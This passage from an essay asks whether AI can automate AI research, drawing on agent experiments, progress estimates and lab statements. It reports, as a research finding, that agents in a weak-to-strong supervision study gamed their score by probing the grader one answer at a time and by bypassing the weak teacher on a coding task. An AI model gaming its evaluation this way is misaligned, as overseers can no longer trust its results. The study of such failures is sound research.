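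Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released closely related results at about the same time, again with considerable help from AI. Tao (2026) explains that they extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a solution by adding small, rapid ripples to a slower flow. The slow flow amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate, and the next, still finer ripples grow in the same way. Earlier versions needed an external force that was not smooth, and Alpöge and Buckmaster made it smooth. By November, they and Matei Coiculescu had removed the force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and had written a proof that people can read.

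These are major theorems proved with an existing approach. Tao describes the strategy for Navier–Stokes without an external force as one of the expected paths. It uses a computer to find an approximate solution, then proves that an exact one lies close to it. The Euler proof solves a less famous problem, but because people can read it, it is more likely to lead to new work than a solution that only a computer can follow.

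In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) raise a broader version of Tao's worry, asking whether AI is "solving" mathematics as people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison fits the existing list of open problems better than it fits mathematics as a whole. The rules and aim of chess never change, whereas mathematicians also invent the objects they study and decide which questions about them are interesting. AI didn't have to do that for the unit distance result or the Riemann proof, because Erdős and Riemann had supplied the questions.

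### Has anything replaced move 37?

In May 2026, ten years after AlphaGo played move 37, Jack Clark remarked that nothing had yet replaced it as the standard example of machine creativity. The Riemann proof is the obvious candidate to replace it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks the proof may be mathematics' move 37 and the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest mental pursuit.

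The proof is clearly a more impressive demonstration of what AI can do than AlphaGo's move 37. It solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for over 160 years, and the suggestion about theta lifts looks like the kind of surprising, fruitful step that made move 37 famous. The unit distance disproof is a clearer example of an AI's own idea, because no mathematician guided the model to its construction.

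Move 37 is still ahead in another respect, because people understood it sooner. Go players could work out why it was good during the same game, and then change how they played. Number theorists know that the Riemann proof is right but are only starting to understand why. Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, two number theorists whom Torres cites from Scientific American, have discussed what its ideas might lead to. If chains of theta lifts also work on other problems, the proof could become a leap as the transformer did, through what people went on to do with it.

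## Can a vague research goal be handed to an AI system?

Proving the Riemann hypothesis is an exact goal for an AI system, because Lean's library already contains the statement to prove. The goal of finding a better architecture than the transformer has no such statement, so somebody has to turn it into a question, choose a score, set a budget and decide when to stop before anyone can run an experiment. If any of these decisions is bad, the result can follow the instructions but miss the original aim.

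### From a goal to an experiment

The question is already difficult because "better" could mean more accurate for the same amount of computation, faster on long texts, or cheaper to run after training. The wording also limits which answers count. A manager who asked for a better recurrent network in 2016 would have accidentally ruled out the transformer, whereas a request for better translation would have allowed it.

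Then there is the score. Training a full-size model for every idea would cost far too much, so researchers usually compare losses on small models. Loss often falls with size roughly as

$$L(n) = E + a\,n^{-b}$$

where *n* is the size of the model, *E* is a floor that no model gets below, and *a* and *b* depend on the design. Suppose that *E* is 2 and that *n* counts multiples of 20 million weights, the size ASI-ARCH used for its first tests. Design A has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.10, and design B has *a* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.13. (These numbers are invented.)

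| Weights | Loss of design A | Loss of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 3.50 | 3.60 |
| 200 million | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 1 billion | 3.01 | 2.96 |
| 20 billion | 2.75 | 2.65 |

An agent that ranks designs by their loss at 20 million weights will choose A. That is a serious mistake if the aim is a large model, since A would need about 83 billion weights to match B at 20 billion. The agent could make this mistake even if it searched perfectly and reported its results honestly.

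Testing larger models would help, but it uses up the compute budget. If the amount of training text grows in step with the model, the compute needed for training grows with the square of the model's size. The compute for 1,000 tests at 20 million weights is enough for only 10 at 200 million, where the two designs are still level, and for less than half of one at a billion. Testing each design at 20, 40 and 80 million weights and looking at the trend takes less compute. B's disadvantage shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06 to 0.03, which suggests that it will overtake A at larger sizes. This still takes 21 times as much compute as the smallest test alone, and it works only if the random variation between training runs is much smaller than these differences.

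The result also depends on when the agent is allowed to stop. If it can stop as soon as it beats the transformer, it will probably return a small refinement, because these are the easiest improvements to find. If it has to continue until it finds something fundamentally different, it may never finish, or it may describe a refinement as fundamental.

Even in a single experiment, the choice of threshold can change whether the result counts as a success. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had AI agents set their success criteria in advance. Four of them, working alone or as teams, tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and reached it, while the fourth set it at 8 points and missed. Three AI reviewers rated all four results as supporting the hypothesis.

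### When people fix the problem and the score

Agents can do very well when people make these decisions for them. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

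$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 64.6 percent scores 0.23 and one that reaches 79.4 percent scores 0.97.

Those two scores come from the study's main comparison, where the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings in a forum. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

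The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they were free to invent methods while the people tuned published ones. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents also had about seven times as many hours. But the gap between the scores is so large that these advantages probably don't explain all of it.

People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the people. A detailed workflow made the agents perform worse. So the agents did best with an exact score and a loosely described method.

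The best-performing ideas worked unevenly on other tasks. The top method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. (They identify it as a method that had scored 0.78, though Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective one.) This was a single attempt, and the researchers suspect they didn't extract a clear enough signal from the larger model. But they also found that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. Reinforcement learning ideas mostly failed on the small models but might have worked on more capable ones, so selecting ideas by score may have excluded good ones as well as favoring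 some that work only in a narrow setting.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had expected. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On the coding task, they skipped the weak teacher and ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but this meant people still had to check how the agents got their high scores.

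In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in small models. They used the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks as the score, which made it harder to score well by improving only some of them. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is zero. The resulting methods also worked on larger models and on benchmarks the agents had not seen. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise.

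### When nobody supplies a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left far more to the agents. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission. Unlike in InnovationEval, the agents had no score to beat.

The team took two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personas" as positions in a space of traits, by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm for when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes much less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work without the correct answers and ignore harmless changes in the data. For each question, an agent running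 Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for graphics chips, and web access.

The authors gave the papers scores of 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Both authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but the problems began after that stage.

The agent working on personas planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it saw some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two, and finished exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then stopped trying to build an alarm from the model's internal workings and wrote a paper arguing that this couldn't be done. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy, because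 a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

Both agents dropped ideas after experiments that were too small to justify it. Suppose that an idea has a 30 percent chance of working. A small experiment detects a real effect a quarter of the time and gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the idea works is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 0.25$$

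so the experiment has barely changed the odds. If it could detect a real effect 90 percent of the time, a negative result would lower the chance to 4 percent. Because the agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, weak experiments removed those first.

Kirgis and colleagues name five failures: poor judgment of what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to design flaws, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and forgetting instructions. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They made poor use of this feedback, though it is uncertain how informative it was, since a reviewer that rejects every paper regardless of quality would also have been right about these two.

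Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. When the team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the failures recurred, though this agent overspent instead, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. The team has not yet tested stronger models such as Fable 5.

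In the weak-to-strong study, Opus 4.6 did better than people on a problem with a score. Here, the newer Opus 4.8 failed on two problems without one. A weaker model can't explain the difference. Part of the reason might be that Opus 4.8 faced a higher standard, since matching a good conference paper is harder than beating a week of tuning.

### Vague requests with clear goals

AI companies report more success with loosely worded tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of the company's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the results, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without corrections. In one of these tasks, an upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and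 access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix.

This request was vague about the method, but its goal was clear because everyone could see whether the jobs still crashed. It is less obvious whether a new architecture is an improvement. The 76 percent figure is therefore good evidence that Claude can find a way to reach a given goal, but weaker evidence that it can judge which goals are worth pursuing.

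The same distinction applies to OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a "fairly under-specified prompt". Post-training is the later stage of training that gives a model particular skills and behaviours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol's instructions were to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that it was running properly. OpenAI's Jason Liu later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model, which would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. That saves a lot of time, but people had already decided what Luna was for and how to train such a model.

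OpenAI's other evidence also comes from tasks with a set goal. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Sol 57.9 percent on an index of progress towards self-improvement, compared with 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The tests behind the index include fixing bugs in research code and speeding up programs for graphics chips. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

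Anthropic also tested judgment more directly, using 129 moments from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed several models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

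With only 129 cases, the margin of error on the 64 percent figure is about 8 points either way. A bigger problem is that all the cases were detours. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 decisions and 129 are detours. Mythos Preview would improve on about 83 of those, but if it chose worse in just a tenth of the other 871, it would make 87 decisions worse. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison of people and models, and uses the researchers' choices as a baseline for comparing models. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is therefore more meaningful than 64 percent being above half, although a Claude judge may prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

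### Judging ideas without a score

If people can't write down a score for a new idea, they can ask experts to judge it, usually through peer review. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025, a version of it had three manuscripts reviewed for a workshop at ICLR, another major machine-learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues report that the reviewers didn't know who had written the manuscripts, and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. The team behind the system then withdrew that manuscript, as agreed in advance.

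This shows that an AI system can produce work that passes for acceptable research at a workshop, but peer review is too noisy to show much more. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Repeated attempts make an acceptance even less informative. If a mediocre paper has a 10 percent chance of getting in, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. (The AI Scientist's developers reported all three of their submissions.)

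Expert ratings of proposals have a different weakness, which is that they may not hold up once the ideas are carried out. In a study by Si and colleagues, researchers who didn't know which ideas came from language models rated the models' ideas as more novel than those of other experts. But Kanke recounts that the models' advantage disappeared in a later study, in which researchers carried out ideas from the first one.

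Any idea chosen for its high rating will probably turn out somewhat worse than the rating suggests. If ratings and results have a correlation of 0.3, ideas rated two standard deviations above average will turn out, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations above. This applies to human ideas too, so it doesn't explain why the models lost their lead. A plausible reason is that raters can see from a proposal how unusual an idea is, but many of its flaws appear only when somebody tries to build it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) notes that models often fail to tell ideas with high potential from ones that are superficially novel but trivial.

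Kanke therefore had every proposal carried out. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments at a time, predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then ran them, and three models judged the results. Of 415 experiments, the judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Only about 5 percent of all the experiments opened a new direction.

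The agents were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing between them. An agent's first choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. AI models did all the judging. Each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on one chip, so the study provides little evidence about ideas that need large experiments.

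*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from six AI models with the work researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models were fairly good at finding the directions a field was working on, but much worse at finding the concrete approaches people pursued. Generating up to 17 times as many ideas didn't close the gap.

By this measure, a brilliant idea that nobody else has had counts as a failure. *IdeaTaste* partly answers this objection with a blinded review, in which experts gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, so most of these were probably weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But the experts judged the ideas only from written descriptions, and a field's current standards are most likely to misjudge the few ideas that might change it. For the same reason, Raileanu's proposal for automated discovery lacks a signal for novelty.

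### Is research taste a separate barrier?

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The improvement on its 129 moments fits this view. So does a result from Chen and colleagues, who collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults the researchers worked on. This comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winner was the best of about 150 methods. But 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

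Wen and colleagues question whether taste is necessary at all. If only results count, agents could make up for poor judgment by trying many different ideas. This worked in their study because each training run took less than two hours and the results could be ranked by score. Taste is more valuable when tests are expensive. Nobody can afford to test hundreds of candidates at 20 billion weights, for example, so this approach wouldn't work for a design whose advantage appears only at that size. The levelling off in *IdeaTaste* also suggests that more ideas don't guarantee enough variety.

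Developers can train taste directly if they have something to reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* did this with reinforcement learning. According to *TIGER* (2026), a paper on tailoring ideas to individual researchers, one model learned from citations which papers the community preferred, and its judgments were then used to reward a second model that generated ideas. This should help a model avoid trivial ideas. But citations also depend on which topics are fashionable, so a model that learns from them may learn to propose whatever is already popular.

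"Taste" includes at least two abilities, which probably won't improve at the same speed. One is predicting which experiment will work. Results arrive within hours or days, so developers can collect thousands of examples to train on, and this ability will probably improve much as coding has. The other is deciding which question is worth years of work. This is harder to train because the answer comes slowly and few examples are as clear as the transformer. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) likewise describes a lack of clear signals for teaching or measuring such judgment. This difficulty isn't evidence that a model could never have the ability.

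For now, companies leave this choice to people. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Kanke cites a METR assessment of AI agents inside four leading companies, which found no sign that any company left its research agenda or budget to agents. Companies may be doing this partly out of caution, since they can gain a great deal from agents that carry out research without letting them decide what it is for.

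## Does AI progress depend on leaps?

If progress rarely depends on a brilliant choice of problem, AI companies lose little by leaving the research agenda to people. In the May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and mostly chooses Lego. Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but may not need such ideas to automate its own development.

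### Scale it up, see what breaks, fix it

On this account, the field advances mostly through routine work. Researchers scale up part of a system that works well, such as its training data or compute, see what breaks, engineer a fix and scale up again. Occasionally someone has an idea that makes everything much more efficient, such as the transformer or the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Anthropic argues much the same in *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Both texts quote Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration.

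AI systems have become very good at the laborious, incremental part of research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Agents do less well on PostTrainBench, where they fine-tune small open models. The best agents' models scored 25 to 28 percent in April 2026, while the versions made by human experts scored 51 percent.

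Anthropic adds that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, shows how much this could help. If people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the remainder *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

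$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With *h* = 5 percent and *s* = 10, the project would go 6.9 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't speed it up more than 20 times. The real limit is probably lower, because a training run takes time on the chips no matter who designed it. If training runs took up a third of a project and AI couldn't shorten them, the project could go at most three times as fast.

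Clark's argument starts from how researchers spend their time, but routine work that takes up 99 percent of their time doesn't necessarily produce 99 percent of the progress. Clark accepts that AI would improve itself more slowly without new insights but doesn't estimate by how much.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mostly from MIT, tried to measure what individual inventions had contributed, to learn whether this gain came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

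Their measure is the "compute-equivalent gain". If an old method reaches some loss *L* with an amount of compute *C*, the gain *f* is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for the same loss:

$$L_{\text{new}}\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = L_{\text{old}}(C)$$

A method that needs 100 units of compute where the old one needed 1,000 has a gain of 10. The gain is written as *f*(*C*) because it can depend on the scale of training, a possibility that earlier estimates usually ignored.

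The researchers first took a small modern transformer, swapped components such as the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and position vectors for older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a set loss. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. If they were independent, multiplying them by the gain from replacing a recurrent network would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the recurrent network, but the actual figure was 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixtures of experts brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

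The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the usual kind of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes up to 29 million weights. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times at a loss that even tiny models can reach, 29 times at a lower loss, and about 77 times when the researchers extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017. The newer components showed almost no such growth. Extrapolating further, to the budgets of 2023, gives these gains:

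| Source | Gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues count the first two rows, which together make up 88 percent, as the innovations whose benefit grows with scale. It is doubtful that the second was a leap, though. An influential 2020 study recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models, and a 2022 study found that model size and the amount of data should grow equally. That correction came from careful measurement, and a research agent might well be able to make one like it. The transformer's 72 percent is therefore a better estimate of how much came from a leap.

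In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, shallow and moderate ideas produced 89 percent of the gains. But every contestant started with a transformer, so those gains exclude the invention that mattered most, the transformer itself.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The budgets of 2023 were far larger than any the team tested, so a small error in how fast the transformer's advantage grows becomes a large error at those budgets. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in growth by 25 percent either way. But few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. The total of 3,360 also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data or from many small improvements that nobody tested. The study ends in 2023, so it doesn't cover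 reasoning models or the many techniques in recent open models, such as Muon.

### How a large gain can look small

A simple example shows why a gain might depend on scale. Suppose that the loss of an old design, measured above the floor that no model can get below, is 4*C*^(−0.10), while the loss of a new design is 4*C*^(−0.15). Here *C* is compute, counted in multiples of a small experiment, and the numbers are invented. To match the old design, the new one needs only *C*^(2/3) units of compute, so its gain is

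$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C^{2/3}} = C^{1/3}$$

The table compares it with a trick that makes the old design twice as efficient at every scale.

| Compute | Loss: old design | Loss: old design with trick | Loss: new design | Gain: trick | Gain: new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.42 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2 | 100 |

The new design outperforms the trick only above eight units of compute. An agent that tests both ideas with one unit will therefore keep the trick, even though the new design would be worth 50 times as much in a full-size model.

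People make this mistake too. The 2020 study's estimate of the right balance between model size and data was wrong partly because its models were too small. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Nobody knows how many such algorithms researchers have thrown away, because nobody had a reason to scale them up.

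Even at the smallest scale in the study, the modern transformer was far more efficient than the LSTM. An agent that tried it on a tiny model would probably have kept it, without realising how important it was. Small tests may therefore make it harder to recognise a leap than to adopt one, although agents could still discard designs that do worse at small scale than the transformer did.

Scale-dependent gains also make leaps harder to distinguish from steady progress. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. In the example, that growth alone would raise the new design's gain by 60 percent a year, without any further ideas. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar figure, 63 percent a year, when they compare increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with LSTMs. When they compare the same models with ordinary transformers, the gain stays at 2.

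Even if Clark is right that the field mostly advances by scaling things up, much of the gain from scaling comes from the transformer, an idea introduced in 2017. Scaling recurrent networks would have achieved much less. Whether scaling can keep producing progress without another such idea depends on how much further transformers can improve.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about this as well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

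Most staff at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided, and more of them saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One professor agreed with the company staff, describing automated research as a "humongous search" through the choices that go into building a model, and saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work. A PhD student doubted that current language models could have paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because it is often impossible to tell in advance whether an idea will shift a paradigm.

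Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that the real bottleneck was validation, and that AI systems can easily produce many ideas but have trouble telling the good ones from the bad. Kanke's later experiments support this view, since the agents proposed worthwhile experiments but were poor at picking the best.

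The split between companies and universities is weak evidence for either side. Company staff see progress firsthand, and one former employee recalled that past arguments for a slowdown "just turned out to be false". But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics described the opposite pressure from colleagues, who reward criticism and might regard anyone who raises such scenarios as a crackpot. The sample is also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. They used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

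### A sudden fall in loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The record shows how well each model, after pretraining alone, predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of the training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is an average of −log *p*, a fall of 0.156 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by *e*^0.156, or 1.17. That probability rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and has risen at a rate of about 17 percent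 a year since. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

An acceleration is surprising because, under the usual power law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Something must have changed at OpenAI, but it needn't have been a new idea, or one from an AI. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of compute already available. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

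The record fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If a company saves up its improvements and releases them together, the loss of its released models will plateau and then drop steeply, even if the ideas arrived at a steady rate.

Other explanations are even more mundane. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some gains to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. More code would especially help on a test made up of code. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,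 which can affect the average loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop.

A major advance can also barely show in the loss. Training models to reason at length is one of the better candidates for a leap since the transformer, but it hardly shows in OpenAI's loss record. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this as a drawback of the measure while publishing Anthropic's own loss record.

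According to Techkoll, two broad indexes of capability, from Epoch AI and METR, show no acceleration in early 2026 to match the fall in loss. METR researchers raise the possibility that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that progress in this skill can improve scores when the loss hardly changes.

Progress on the capability indexes did speed up at other times. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that it roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody did so for OpenAI's, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Both accelerations might simply reflect when each company began training reasoning models on a large scale. Even then, the cause is hard to isolate because, according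 to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, several changes came within the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more compute for each answer.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of it (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI already wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. These findings weaken any argument that infers faster progress from the amount of code AI writes, including arguments based on the 80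 percent that Anthropic reports for Claude.

Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu sounded quite different in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true. If AI makes researchers twice as productive while further improvements become twice as hard to find, AI contributes a great deal but the pace of progress stays the same. The purposes also differ, since a safety report, unlike an interview, has to justify its conclusions.

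These statements and the loss record show how fast the models improved but not what improved them, so they can't settle whether leaps were involved. A hundred small adjustments can lower the loss as much as one new architecture. A leap might also make no visible difference for years, until someone trains a large enough model. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help. A constant reduction in compute would suggest ordinary refinements, while a reduction that grows with scale would more closely resemble the change from LSTMs to transformers. But better data can also produce the second pattern, so the plot would narrow down the explanations without identifying the right one.

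### If AI only climbs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a scenario in which AI systems keep improving existing methods but never replace them. Its exponential trends might turn out to be S-curves, and more compute and data might not give AI systems the judgment of a great researcher. Further progress would then need a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has started to level off. That is only weak evidence, since the ceiling of an S-curve can't be predicted from its early part.

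If AI sped up improvements to an existing approach, the field would reach that approach's ceiling sooner, but the ceiling would not rise. On the logistic curve, going from 50 to 95 percent of the ceiling takes *b* ln 19, or about 2.9*b*. With *b* equal to 2 years, that is almost six years, and an AI that made every improvement four times as fast would cut it to about a year and a half. If people found a new approach once a decade, and each one raised the ceiling tenfold, the field would still improve only tenfold per decade in the long run. Most of each decade's progress would come early, with little more until the next approach.

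The wait might be shorter than that, because AI could also help people find the next approach. New approaches often look worse than old ones until somebody has tuned them, and agents can do in days the tuning that might take a team months. More unpromising-looking ideas would then get a fair test. According to Lorica, Pachocki goes further and thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

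Compute could also run short before ideas do. If most of the transformer's benefit comes from training ever larger models, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic gains as well as growth in model size. Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage would make new scale-dependent ideas harder to discover, since researchers couldn't run the large experiments needed to find them.

Research might also become narrower. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Hao and colleagues, which Djajadikerta's warning about "hypernormal science" draws on, found this narrowing in AI-assisted research. Each scientist may be sensible to work where the tools are most useful, even if the field as a whole explores less. AI companies have a similar incentive to focus on problems with a clear score, because agents progress fastest on these.

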